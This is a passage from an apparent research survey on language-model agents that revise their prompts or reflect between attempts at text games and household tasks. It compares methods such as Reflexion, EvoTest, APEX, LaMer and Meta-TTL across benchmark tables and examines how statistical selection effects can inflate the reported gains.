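The agent in the first row is the retry control. It gets 50 attempts like the others, and one lucky episode barely raises its average. Reflexion earned almost three times as much, which luck can't explain. Raw transcripts added only two points to the control's average, so in these games the agent needed to have the lessons drawn for it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the actor, the averages were 12 for no learning, 34 for Reflexion and 50 for EvoTest. When He and colleagues repeated the Gemini experiment with five random seeds, they got nearly the same averages.

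The gain depends heavily on the game. EvoTest won *Detective* and *Library*, which no other method did, but in *Balances* and *Temple* it beat Reflexion by only two points. Its 14 per cent score in *Zork I* is an average of 49 points out of 350.

He and colleagues removed EvoTest's parts one at a time. Without prompt rewriting, its result in *Detective* fell from 94 to 52 per cent. Removing the memory lowered it by 12 points, and removing the changes to settings or routines lowered it by less. The result also depends on the evolver, which was o3, a stronger model than the actor. When Qwen3-32B played both roles, EvoTest reached 68 per cent in *Detective*, still ahead of GRPO on the same model.

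All this is level 1 learning, in which the agent plays the same instance of a game again. The evolver is instructed to collect the commands that earned points or were needed for progress into a step-by-step walkthrough. A prompt with this walkthrough is very useful for the next episode of that game, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if a key were in a different room.

EARN, a later method described in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), has the program store the best route it has found and replay it in the final episodes for as long as the game matches the record. In the last four episodes on Jericho, replay eliminated 79 to 86 per cent of the usual requests for candidate commands. EARN had the best or equal best final score in 14 of 15 combinations of game and budget. A high score late in a long session can therefore come from replaying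 a stored route, with few new decisions by the model.

### Settling for a good enough route

Repeating what worked can keep an agent from finding something better. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Reflexion with an agent without memory in a small maze. Reflexion settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the room worth 80, which the agent without memory sometimes found. In three Jericho games, Reflexion likewise tended to have a higher average score but a lower maximum. Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse.

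Which agent ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared by average score or best score. Suppose one agent earns 40 points in every episode, while another earns 80 in one episode out of ten and 20 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 40 against 26. But over 50 episodes the second is almost certain to reach 80 at least once, so it would have the higher best score.

APEX tries to keep the average high without giving up the search. It maintains a map of milestones, such as taking the lamp, with a note of which ones must come first. The agent works like this:

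1. Among the milestones whose prerequisites it has met, the agent first tries any that it has never attempted.
2. If there are none, the program draws a random number for each milestone *v* from a normal distribution with mean *r̄*(*v*) and standard deviation √(Var(*v*) / *n*(*v*)), and the agent pursues the milestone with the highest draw. Here *r̄* is the average reward so far, Var its variance and *n* the number of attempts. A milestone with uncertain value thus gets another chance even if its average is low.
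3. Every five episodes, a model corrects the map and passes credit for rewards back to the milestones that made them possible. It also adds up to six things that the agent saw but never tried. These additions stop after episode 30.

APEX multiplies credit by 0.6 for each link back from a reward. In the cellar game, the 10-point treasure would therefore give lighting the lamp a credit of 6 and taking the lamp a credit of 3.6.

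Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to test the methods on nine Jericho games, with 50 episodes of 120 steps. The scores are averages over the last five episodes.

| Game | No learning | Reflexion | ACE | EvoTest | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 39.8 | 59.8 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Zork III | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 20.8 |
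| Pentari | 6.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 35.0 | 19.2 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.6 | 8.4 | 56.8 | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 144.0 | 198.0 | 314.0 | 322.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

APEX came first in every game, though its 73 points in *Zork I* were only about a fifth of the maximum. Without the step that adds untried actions, its score fell from 46 to 24 in *Pentari* and from 29 to 5 in *Ztuu*. In *Pentari*, the useful addition was opening a chest that the agent had seen but never deliberately tried to open, and the average score then rose from 28 to 43.

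### When reflection adds little or does harm

Small models gain less reliably. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 Atari video games into text and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After each episode the agent criticised its own play, and it saw up to three of these critiques during the next episode. The benefits varied greatly with the model and the game. A game manual or an expert's demonstration helped much more, with average improvements of over 100 per cent. The suite allows games of up to 100,000 steps, but these runs stopped at 1,000 to save money, so they provide little evidence of how well reflection works over the full length.

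Reflexion can also hurt an agent that was doing well. *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compares Reflexion on ScienceWorld with ReAct and the paper's own method, Sweet&Sour. Sweet&Sour also has the agent reflect each time it reaches a subgoal, and the agent can use that reflection immediately.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
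|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.5 | 24.8 | 36.0 |
| Reflexion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| Sweet&Sour, failures only | 24.6 | 31.1 | 44.9 |
| Sweet&Sour | 32.5 | 44.6 | 54.6 |

Even with up to four rounds to build up its memory, Reflexion scored only about one point higher than ReAct when both used the small Llama model. With GPT-4o, it gained nine points on average but did worse than ReAct on 11 of the 30 tasks. In one task about building an electrical circuit, it scored 24.7 and ReAct scored 55.6. Lippmann and colleagues think that an agent that reflects only on failures has no reflections to draw on after a good start. Sweet&Sour's scores fell when it learned only from failures, which supports this explanation.

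The circuit task is weaker evidence. In *RefRea*, Mai, Yin and colleagues ran Reflexion and ReAct on ScienceWorld with Qwen2-72B, and Reflexion scored slightly higher on the circuit task, 43.3 to 41.0. But the general pattern recurred. Reflexion had the higher overall average, 42.9 to 33.3, yet it scored 47.3 on a melting-point task where ReAct scored 100, and it was slightly behind across the longest tasks. Mai and colleagues' own system, which moves a reflection into long-term memory only after the agent has earned a reward while using it, averaged 52.0.

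Reflection is riskier when a model has to judge its own answers than when a game gives it a score. GPT-4, for example, rewrote correct programs because it had no tests to run. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) strictly tests ChatGPT's ability to reflect without outside feedback. Reflection improved its answers on one set of questions and made them worse on another. The main experiments used a single 2023 version of ChatGPT, but the conclusions also held for LLaMA-2 and Mixtral.

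*Self-Contrast* (2024) suggests that reflection can fail because models judge their own answers poorly. When reflection failed to correct a wrong answer, the model's feedback was overconfident in 53.5 per cent of cases and changed from one evaluation to the next in another 45.3 per cent. The models tested are old, and newer ones may judge themselves better.

### Why published rankings disagree

EvoTest beat Reflexion in *Zork I* in the experiment of He and colleagues, and lost to it in the main APEX experiment. Careless copying is an unlikely explanation, since the first author of EvoTest is also an author of APEX. The model matters more. Li and colleagues repeated the APEX comparison with two other models, and the order reversed:

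| Model | No learning | Reflexion | EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.8 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.6 |

The baseline scores also differ. Without learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 10 points in He and colleagues' tests on *Zork I*, while Gemini 3 Flash earned almost 40 with ten more steps per episode. A method that mainly supplies the opening moves helps less when the model already finds them by itself.

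Step limits and numbers of episodes vary even more between other papers. Sun and colleagues allowed 30, 50 or 70 steps per episode, and the same number of episodes. Lou and colleagues, who found that Reflexion scored lower than an agent that never adapts in three Jericho games, allowed six episodes of at most 50 steps. In a short episode, an agent can't reach points that take many steps to earn, and in a short session it has little time to recover from a bad lesson. Papers also average scores over different episodes. Averaging over the whole session favors agents that learn quickly, while averaging over the last four or five episodes favors agents that have stopped experimenting by then.

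The games also differ in the feedback they give. EvoTest's memory of commands that earned points helps in Jericho but would stay nearly empty in ALFWorld, which gives no points along the way. Reflexion also varies between studies. Shinn and colleagues kept at most three reflections, whereas He and colleagues let them accumulate.

Finally, many of the differences may be due to chance. He et al. used five seeds for their Gemini runs. Every average in the main APEX table is a multiple of 0.2, as five whole-number scores from a single run would produce, so the reported spread probably describes the last five episodes of one run rather than the variation between runs. In *Detective*, Reflexion averaged 144 points with a spread of 98. APEX's lead in *Deephome* is too large to dismiss as chance, but its lead over EvoTest in *Detective*, 322 to 314, could easily disappear in a second run.

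### Why a revision fails

Sometimes the reflector misdiagnoses a failure. In *Library*, the player has to get a biography out of the building. In the first episode, the agent studied by He and colleagues found the book but got stuck at the security alarm. It mistook the alarm for a problem with the rare books room and kept relocking the door. Asking a technician about the gates helped, but the player earns no points for typing that command. EvoTest's prompt included the command by episode 11, so a reflector can correct a wrong diagnosis given enough episodes.

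Many agents don't correct the cause of a failure when they revise. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports an experiment in which models revised failed answers to an open-ended task. Their pass rates rose, but they repeated the same kind of failure in 85 per cent of 567 attempts, compared with about 75 per cent expected by chance.

The actor may also ignore a correct reflection. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes tests that altered the experience given to agents and checked whether their behaviour changed. Agents reliably depended on raw transcripts but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons, partly because the lessons weren't specific enough. Raw transcripts hardly helped in the Jericho results, which seems to conflict with this finding, but 50 episodes of a long game produce far more text than a few attempts at a short task. If the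 actor finds nothing useful in that much text, a lesson it follows half the time can still help more.

If the reflector doesn't check whether the actor followed its advice, it may discard a good rule or keep rewording a bad one. Lou and colleagues tested a reflector that, in *Balances*, advised adding a silver coin to one side of the scales, and the next episode failed. The actor had done exactly as told, so the reflector concluded the idea was wrong and dropped it.

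Other lessons are true only in one state of the game. In the cellar game, "going down is safe" is correct for a player with a lit lamp and fatal for one without. If the actor records it after a successful episode, the higher score will seem to confirm it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues more generally that improvement on the current task is an unreliable reason to store a lesson, because many lessons that help once are too broad. EARN guards against this by comparing the current situation with the recorded one before replaying each stored command, but the game's text doesn't always reveal the difference.

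## Can a model be trained to revise prompts better?

In most of the systems described so far, the reflector never gets better at drawing lessons. Researchers can try to improve it by rewriting its instructions, as Lou and colleagues do with the meta-prompt, or by training its weights with reinforcement learning. In the second approach, the reflector writes advice, the actor plays the game using it, and the training program adjusts the reflector's weights to make advice that worked more likely.

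### Retroformer, a forerunner

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, trained a reflector to help GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose weights they couldn't change. The reflector was LongChat, a model with 7 billion weights, and they trained only a small add-on to it with at most 2.25 million. As in Reflexion, the actor tried each failed task again after reading a reflection. The reflection's rating was the change in the score:

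*r* = *Gᵢ₊₁* − *Gᵢ*

Here *Gᵢ* is the score of attempt *i*. Yao and colleagues set the actor's temperature to zero so that most of the change would come from the reflection rather than chance.

One example is a question about a spin-off of the cartoon *Teen Titans*. The actor's answer had included both the original series and the spin-off. The untrained reflector's new plan repeated the steps that had failed, while the trained reflector produced an instruction to focus on the spin-off.

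With GPT-3 as the actor, the better version of Retroformer solved 97.8 per cent of 134 ALFWorld tasks with one retry, while Reflexion solved 76.9 per cent. With four retries, they solved 100 and 84.3 per cent. The gains were much smaller on the Wikipedia questions of HotPotQA (54 per cent against 50) and in the simulated shop WebShop (36 against 35).

Training may not account for the whole gain. At test time Retroformer wrote several reflections and used the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, which Reflexion doesn't do. Retroformer also reports no result for LongChat before training, so the comparison is between two different reflectors. Each reflection only had to help with the task the agent had just failed.

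### Advice for tasks the actor has not seen

Shalev and colleagues set their reflector a harder problem, which they call In-context Training. The actor gets only one attempt at each task, so advice is worth something only if it helps with other tasks of the same type. The loop runs as follows:

1. The actor plays a batch of *k* tasks of one type, with *k* either 3 or 5. Its first system prompt describes the game in general terms and tells it to think before each action.
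2. The reflector reads this prompt and the full transcripts. It writes an analysis and then a complete new system prompt.
3. The program scores the new prompt on a fixed set of validation tasks of the same type. The reflector doesn't see these games.
4. The actor plays a fresh batch with the new prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. After ten turns the program returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

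The aim is to find the prompt *sp*\* that maximises the actor's total reward on the validation tasks:

*sp*\* = arg max Σ *R*(actor, *e*, *sp*)

The sum is over the validation tasks *e*, and *R* is the reward the actor earns on each task with prompt *sp*. As in Meta-Prompt, the reflector sees only the latest batch and the current prompt, so a lesson from an earlier batch stays in the prompt only if every later rewrite keeps it.

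To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues first ran 128 of these loops for four turns each with an untrained model. This gave them 512 records, each with a prompt, a batch of tasks and the transcripts. In training, the reflector reads a record and writes eight candidate prompts. The actor then replays the same batch with each candidate, whose reward is the average result:

ℛ(*sp*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(actor, *eⱼ*, *sp*)

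The training method, GRPO, compares each candidate with the average of its group of eight. It makes candidates above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The actor's weights never change. Both models start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training one reflector took about 20 hours on four processors.

Replaying the batch tests every candidate prompt on the same tasks, so no prompt scores higher just because its tasks were easier. But it also rewards advice that suits only those tasks. In the cellar game, "the lamp is on the kitchen table" would get full marks on replay but fail in a house where the lamp is in the bedroom. The reflector's instructions are to write for future tasks, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. A larger batch reduces the problem somewhat because one prompt then has to suit more houses.

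Larger batches also reduce the chance that a record provides no training signal. GRPO cannot favour one candidate over another when all eight score zero. If the actor won 5 per cent of its plays whatever the prompt, all eight candidates would score zero on 29 per cent of batches of three (0.95²⁴) but on only 13 per cent of batches of five (0.95⁴⁰).

### Results on new types of task

To rule out the possibility that the reflectors had simply memorised prompts, Shalev and colleagues tested each one on types of task it had not met in training. They trained the ALFWorld reflectors on picking up and placing an object, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and heating one, then tested them on cooling an object and placing two objects. They trained a second pair of reflectors on four kinds of small MiniHack room, including ones where the player has to eat, wield or wear an item. The test rooms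 were dark or required the player to read an item, put one on or zap a wand.

The table gives the average success rate of the winning prompts over ten runs, in per cent.

| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and Place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Pick Two | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
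| Dark | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| PutOn | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Zap with batches of three, where it scored 14.1 per cent and the untrained model 18.8. Shalev and colleagues point out that Zap is the hardest task, and a batch of three may contain no success to learn from.

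Some of the advice was plainly new. No training task involved reading, but after processing a few games from the Read rooms, a trained reflector generated advice to pick up an item "or read it, depending on the situation". In Cool and Place, a reflector identified that the actor had no method for cooling things and directed it to look for the fridge. Reading a scroll instead of eating an apple is a new task type, level 3 of the five levels of generalisation, but it is still similar to the training tasks.

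Training the reflector added an average of 3.4 points with batches of three transcripts and 8.5 points with batches of five. Part of the 8.5-point gain is because the untrained reflector did worse with five transcripts than with three. When each reflector uses its better batch size for each task, the trained one leads by 3.5 to 7.9 points, with an average of 6.

In Cool and Place with batches of three, the standard deviation over ten runs was 10.9 points without training and 10.1 with it. The difference of 6.8 points therefore has a standard error of about 4.7, and chance could easily produce it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 12.9-point difference in Pick Two with batches of five, which has a standard error of about 3. But Shalev and colleagues trained only one reflector for each benchmark and batch size, so the ten runs don't measure how much the result would change if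 the reflector were trained again.

### Picking the best of ten

The comparison with the initial prompt is less fair than the comparison between reflectors. The program scores ten revised prompts on the validation tasks and reports the highest score, but the figure for the initial prompt is an average. Even ten copies of one prompt would get different scores, because the actor plays differently each time, and the best of them would look like an improvement.

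The size of this effect can be estimated from the published standard deviations. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. In the Dark rooms, the initial prompt averaged 35.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.2, so the best of ten tries with that prompt unchanged would score about 46 per cent. The untrained reflector's winning prompts scored 48.4 and 42.8 per cent, so they may have been no better than the initial prompt.

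The same calculation gives about 20 per cent for Cool and Place, 38 for Pick Two, 39 for Read, 33 for PutOn and 19 for Zap. The untrained reflector easily beats the estimate in Cool and Place but falls below it in eight of the ten comparisons on the other five tasks, including Dark. In PutOn with batches of five, its best prompt out of ten averaged 22.8 per cent, less than a single try with the initial prompt, so its revisions must usually have made the prompt worse. The trained reflector with batches of five beats the estimate on all six tasks, though by less than four percentage points in Pick Two, Dark, Read and PutOn.

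The large rise in Cool and Place, from 13.3 to more than 40 per cent, is therefore real but not typical. The initial prompt was evidently missing something simple that any reflector could supply. In other tasks, much of the apparent gain from revising the prompt could come from picking the best of ten attempts. Selection is less likely to explain the difference between the trained and untrained reflectors, since both had ten attempts, but it does favour a reflector whose prompts vary more in quality. Scoring each winning prompt again on a third set of tasks would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

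Selecting a prompt also requires many plays. In MiniHack, choosing among ten prompts using 32 validation tasks took 320 plays, while the reflector learned from only 30 or 50. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of tasks for comparing prompts may not exist in practice.

They also report that performance kept rising after the fourth turn, although the training records covered only four. But the curve shows the best score so far, which can't fall. If all ten prompts were equally good, the winning prompt would come after the fourth turn in 60 per cent of runs. The actual shares were 55 and 45 per cent in ALFWorld and 32.5 and 37.5 per cent in MiniHack, though ties go to the earlier prompt, which lowers the shares a little. A better sign of late improvement comes from ALFWorld with batches of three, where the tenth turn produced the winning prompt in five of 20 runs, compared with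 the two expected by chance.

### From grid dungeons to household chores

Shalev and colleagues then used the MiniHack-trained reflectors in ALFWorld, which is level 4. The commands, goals and look of the game all change, but the actor still writes a thought and then an action.

| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained in MiniHack, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained in MiniHack, batches of 5 |
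|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and Place | 78.1 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| Examine in Light | 45.2 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
| Clean and Place | 34.4 | 56.7 | 39.6 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Heat and Place | 16.6 | 25.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Cool and Place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Pick Two | 28.2 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 35.0 |

With batches of five, the trained reflector beat the untrained one on four of the six tasks and lost by four or five points on the other two. With batches of three, it lost on all six, by nearly 15 points on the Cool and Place task. Shalev and colleagues attribute this failure to rewards being scarcer when training with small batches.

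Even the successful transfer brought only a modest gain. In ALFWorld, the untrained reflector works better with batches of three, averaging 52.3 per cent over the six tasks. The reflector trained in MiniHack with batches of five averaged 54.0 per cent, and nearly all of its lead comes from two tasks, Examine in Light and Heat and Place. One of the two reflectors transferred, in one direction, between two environments. This shows that skill at drawing lessons can carry over from one game to another, but not that it usually does.

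### LaMer: learning to use a failed attempt

Shalev and colleagues left the actor unchanged, so it never learned to play in a way that gives the reflector useful material. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both act and reflect. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, stopping when it succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, which is added to its prompt for the next attempt along with the transcript.

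Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a command only for what follows in the same episode. LaMer also gives it credit for later episodes. For a command in episode *n*, the return is

*G* = *gₙ* + *δ* · *gₙ₊₁* + *δ*² · *gₙ₊₂* + …

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *gₙ* is the discounted reward still to come in the current episode.
- *gₙ₊₁*, *gₙ₊₂* and so on are the discounted rewards of the later episodes, each counted from its start.
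- *δ* is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.6, that makes later episodes count for less.

Suppose the player in the cellar game goes down without a light, dies, writes in its reflection that the cellar is dark, and wins on the second attempt. Ordinary training gives the first descent a return of 0. LaMer gives it 0.6 × 7.29, or about 4.4, because it led to a win worth 7.29. If the win came only on the third attempt, the return would be 2.6. Winning at once is still worth more, so the model has a reason to explore only when it doesn't know what to do. LaMer rewards the reflection in the same way, based on the episode that follows it.

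Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested it on WebShop and two puzzles written out as text. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. In Minesweeper, the player uncovers a grid and infers from numbers where the mines are. GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method in the comparison, got the same number of practice episodes as their method. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

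| Method | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | Minesweeper, 1 | Minesweeper, 3 | WebShop, 1 | WebShop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO with memory | – | 47.9 | – | 60.4 | – | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in two of the three environments but overtakes it by the second. This would be expected if the model had learned to use the first attempt partly to explore.

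The third row controls for memory of earlier attempts. Each attempt at Minesweeper uses the same board, so a player that remembers where it hit a mine has an advantage over one that starts afresh. When Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO model its earlier transcripts and reflections, it improved by four or five points in the puzzles and got slightly worse in WebShop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points. A record of past failures evidently helps a model little if it hasn't been trained to use one.

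Part of LaMer's improvement between attempts may still come simply from retrying. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which uses LaMer as a baseline, attributes the gain from retries in its own tests to a mixture of extra attempts, recovery from mistakes and retained experience. GiGPO gains little from retrying because it plays in much the same way each time. LaMer's play is more varied, so it would gain more than GiGPO even if it remembered nothing. Wiping LaMer's memory between attempts would show how much of its improvement comes from retrying alone.

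The reflections do seem to matter in the puzzles. LaMer solved 34.8 per cent of Sokoban tasks with only transcripts in memory and 56.4 per cent with only reflections. In Minesweeper, the figures were 69.5 and 80.5 per cent. Keeping both was no better than keeping only the reflections. In WebShop, adding reflections to the transcripts made no difference.

LaMer's reflections can also contradict themselves. In one Minesweeper example, the trained model recommends a cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then adds that it is next to a revealed 2. The reward depends only on how the next attempt goes, so training does not directly penalize contradictions.

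#### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

Jiang and colleagues next tested both models, without further training, on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and Minesweeper boards with more mines. Both models did worse, but LaMer still led by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards.

They also trained models on four types of ALFWorld chore and tested them on two others, cooling and placing two objects, a split that Shalev and colleagues later adopted. LaMer solved 81.0 per cent of the cooling tasks, compared with 58.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2 per cent of the tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0. LaMer also did better on the familiar chores, by 22 points in the case of cleaning, so a large part of its lead on the new ones comes from being better overall. But its average success rate fell less between the familiar chores and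 the new ones, from 94 per cent to 66, while that of ordinary training fell from 83 to 47.

These percentages can't be compared with the 49.2 per cent that Shalev and colleagues reached in cooling, because LaMer's player had itself been trained on household chores and had learned how ALFWorld works. For the same reason, LaMer's results don't show how much of its improvement came from writing better reflections and how much from playing better.

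#### How well LaMer's lead holds up

LaMer also beat GiGPO on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 20.3 per cent to GiGPO's 6.3 in Sokoban and 65.6 to 42.2 in Minesweeper. LaMer takes about twice as long to train, because each episode can start only after the previous one ends.

The comparison was less favourable to LaMer when Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran it in *MAGE*. They trained Qwen3-4B with both LaMer and GiGPO, and let the model reason at length before acting, an option Jiang and colleagues had switched off. LaMer scored slightly higher than GiGPO in ALFWorld (89.8 per cent to 88.3) but lower in Sokoban (68.8 to 71.9) and WebShop (70.3 to 79.7). A model that reasons for longer may solve more tasks at the first attempt and so have less to gain from learning across attempts. Yang and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best possible results from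 LaMer.

Their own method, MAGE, rewards each episode by its improvement on the one before. Over three episodes the improvements add up to the result of the last one:

*R₁* + (*R₂* − *R₁*) + (*R₃* − *R₂*) = *R₃*

Before any discounting, a poor first attempt therefore carries no penalty if the last one succeeds. MAGE reached 91.4 per cent in ALFWorld, 77.3 per cent in Sokoban and 100 per cent in WebShop. The method suits a player who can fail at first without serious consequences, unlike a customer in a real shop.

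Training across episodes can also work without written reflections. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the transcripts of earlier episodes in the prompt and rewarded the model for the number of episodes it won out of three. They trained on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, then tested on two new games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2 on these and did far better than the same kind of model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger models gained more. The test games differ more from the training games than cooling tasks do from heating tasks, which suggests that variety in the training games matters more than whether the model puts its lessons into words. However, the episodes are very short, with at most nine moves in the maze and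 three guesses in Mastermind.

### A small trained reflector against a large untrained one

*Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested, outside games, whether training only makes up for the weakness of a small model, in which case a stronger model could revise prompts without it. The reflector reads ten attempted problems, with the correct answers, and rewrites the actor's instructions for further problems of the same kind. The problems come from BIRD, which requires database queries in the language SQL, and MMLU-Redux, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

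They reward a revision by the change it makes to the actor's accuracy on a fixed set of problems:

*r* = *R̄*(*c₁*) − *R̄*(*c₀*)

Here *c₀* is the old prompt, *c₁* the new one and *R̄* the average score. If the reward were just the new score, a revision that lowered accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent would get a higher reward than one that raised it from 30 to 60. GRPO avoids this problem by comparing only revisions of the same prompt, but if every revision makes the prompt worse, it still encourages the least bad one. Chen and colleagues' rule discourages them all. On BIRD, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with their rule and 63.0 per cent with GRPO.

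The actor in every row of the next table is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so only the reflector differs.

| Reflector | BIRD (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 67.3 | 73.3 |

On BIRD, the untrained model gained 5 points over the starting prompt, and training added another 5, enough for a small model to overtake GPT-5 at this one task. On MMLU-Redux, training added only 2 points, and GEPA, which involves no training, reached 73.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that MMLU-Redux questions have less in common. Every BIRD query in a run uses the same database, so a lesson about its columns helps with the next query, but answering one econometrics question may not help with another.

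These scores are also the best of many, in this case 25 rounds. Picking the best inflates them less than in In-context Training, because each score averages eight answers to each of 50 problems. The program can also return to an earlier prompt when a new one fails. This raised the untrained reflector's average on BIRD from 59.8 to 62.2 per cent, about half the improvement that training provided. Without it, accuracy on one database fell from 56 per cent to below 30 after a few bad edits and never recovered.

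The trained reflector also raised the accuracy of a different actor, a specialist SQL model, from 57.7 to 64.4 per cent. This shows that its advice can help another model, but not how much the training contributed, because an untrained reflector might have produced some of the same gain.

Trained reflectors therefore beat their untrained versions by around 2 to 9 points on average, and the untrained models' own ability varies greatly from task to task. Training seems to help most when there is a shared lesson that the untrained model has trouble finding, as when Qwen2.5-7B had five transcripts to read in Pick Two. It has not yet produced a general reflector. Chen and colleagues trained a separate reflector for each kind of problem, and the one trained on MiniHack did worse in Cool and Place than an untrained one. All the trained reflectors had between 4 and 8 billion weights. A much stronger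 model may already find most of the lessons these small ones learned from training, or it may gain as much from training as they did.

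## Can the instructions for revising be improved without training the model?

The meta-prompt, which tells the reflector how to revise the actor's instructions, is text, so a program can try different versions and keep the ones that help actors learn fastest. Anyone can rewrite the instructions GPT-5 reads this way, even though only OpenAI can train its weights.

In *metaTextGrad*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tried this on question answering. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, GPT-4o revised its prompt, and o1 revised GPT-4o's instructions for doing so. Average accuracy over four sets of questions was 53 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the best rival method. The lead came from two tasks, sorting words and completing sequences of brackets. On the two sets of exam questions, at least one rival method did better.

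Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn-at-Test-Time*, applied the idea to agents that attempt the same task several times. They published their method, Meta-TTL, in April 2026 and later revised the search and the experiments.

### The two loops

In the main experiments, the actor is Gemini 3 Flash and the reflector is GPT-5. The inner loop is ordinary prompt revision:

1. The actor plays an episode of up to 50 commands, starting with a generic system prompt.
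2. The reflector reads the meta-prompt and the record of every episode so far, then writes new instructions. These replace the actor's whole system prompt.
3. The game restarts. A session in Jericho has six episodes, so the reflector revises the prompt five times.

The outer loop revises the meta-prompt. In the later version it works like this:

1. The program picks a training task and runs a complete session with the current meta-prompt.
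2. A model reads the session and sets aside the facts that belong only to that task.
3. It then diagnoses what went wrong in the revising and proposes a new meta-prompt with a more general strategy.
4. The program runs one session with the old meta-prompt and one with the new on each validation task.
5. It keeps the new meta-prompt if its average score, adjusted for the differences between tasks, is higher.

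In the cellar game, step 2 would set aside the fact that the lamp is on the kitchen table. Step 3 might then add an instruction to list every object the actor passed before it died.

Running the old meta-prompt again in every round takes more play, but it limits the influence of luck. In the first version, the program stored the best score any meta-prompt had reached on each task, so one lucky session could keep a poor meta-prompt from being replaced. After the last round, the meta-prompt stays fixed, and only the inner loop runs on new tasks.

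### Scoring a whole session

To compare meta-prompts, the program needs one number for a session of *K* episodes. Lou and colleagues use a weighted average in which later episodes count for more:

*W* = (1·*J₁* + 2·*J₂* + … + *K*·*J_K*) / ((1 + 2 + … + *K*) · *J*ₘₐₓ)

Here *Jₖ* is the score in episode *k* and *J*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score in the game. With six episodes the weights add up to 21. If the maximum is 100, three sessions with the same average come out like this:

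| Scores in episodes 1 to 6 | Average | Weighted sum | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 35 | 910 | 910 / 2,100 = 0.433 |
| 35, 35, 35, 35, 35, 35 | 35 | 735 | 735 / 2,100 = 0.350 |
| 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 35 | 560 | 560 / 2,100 = 0.267 |

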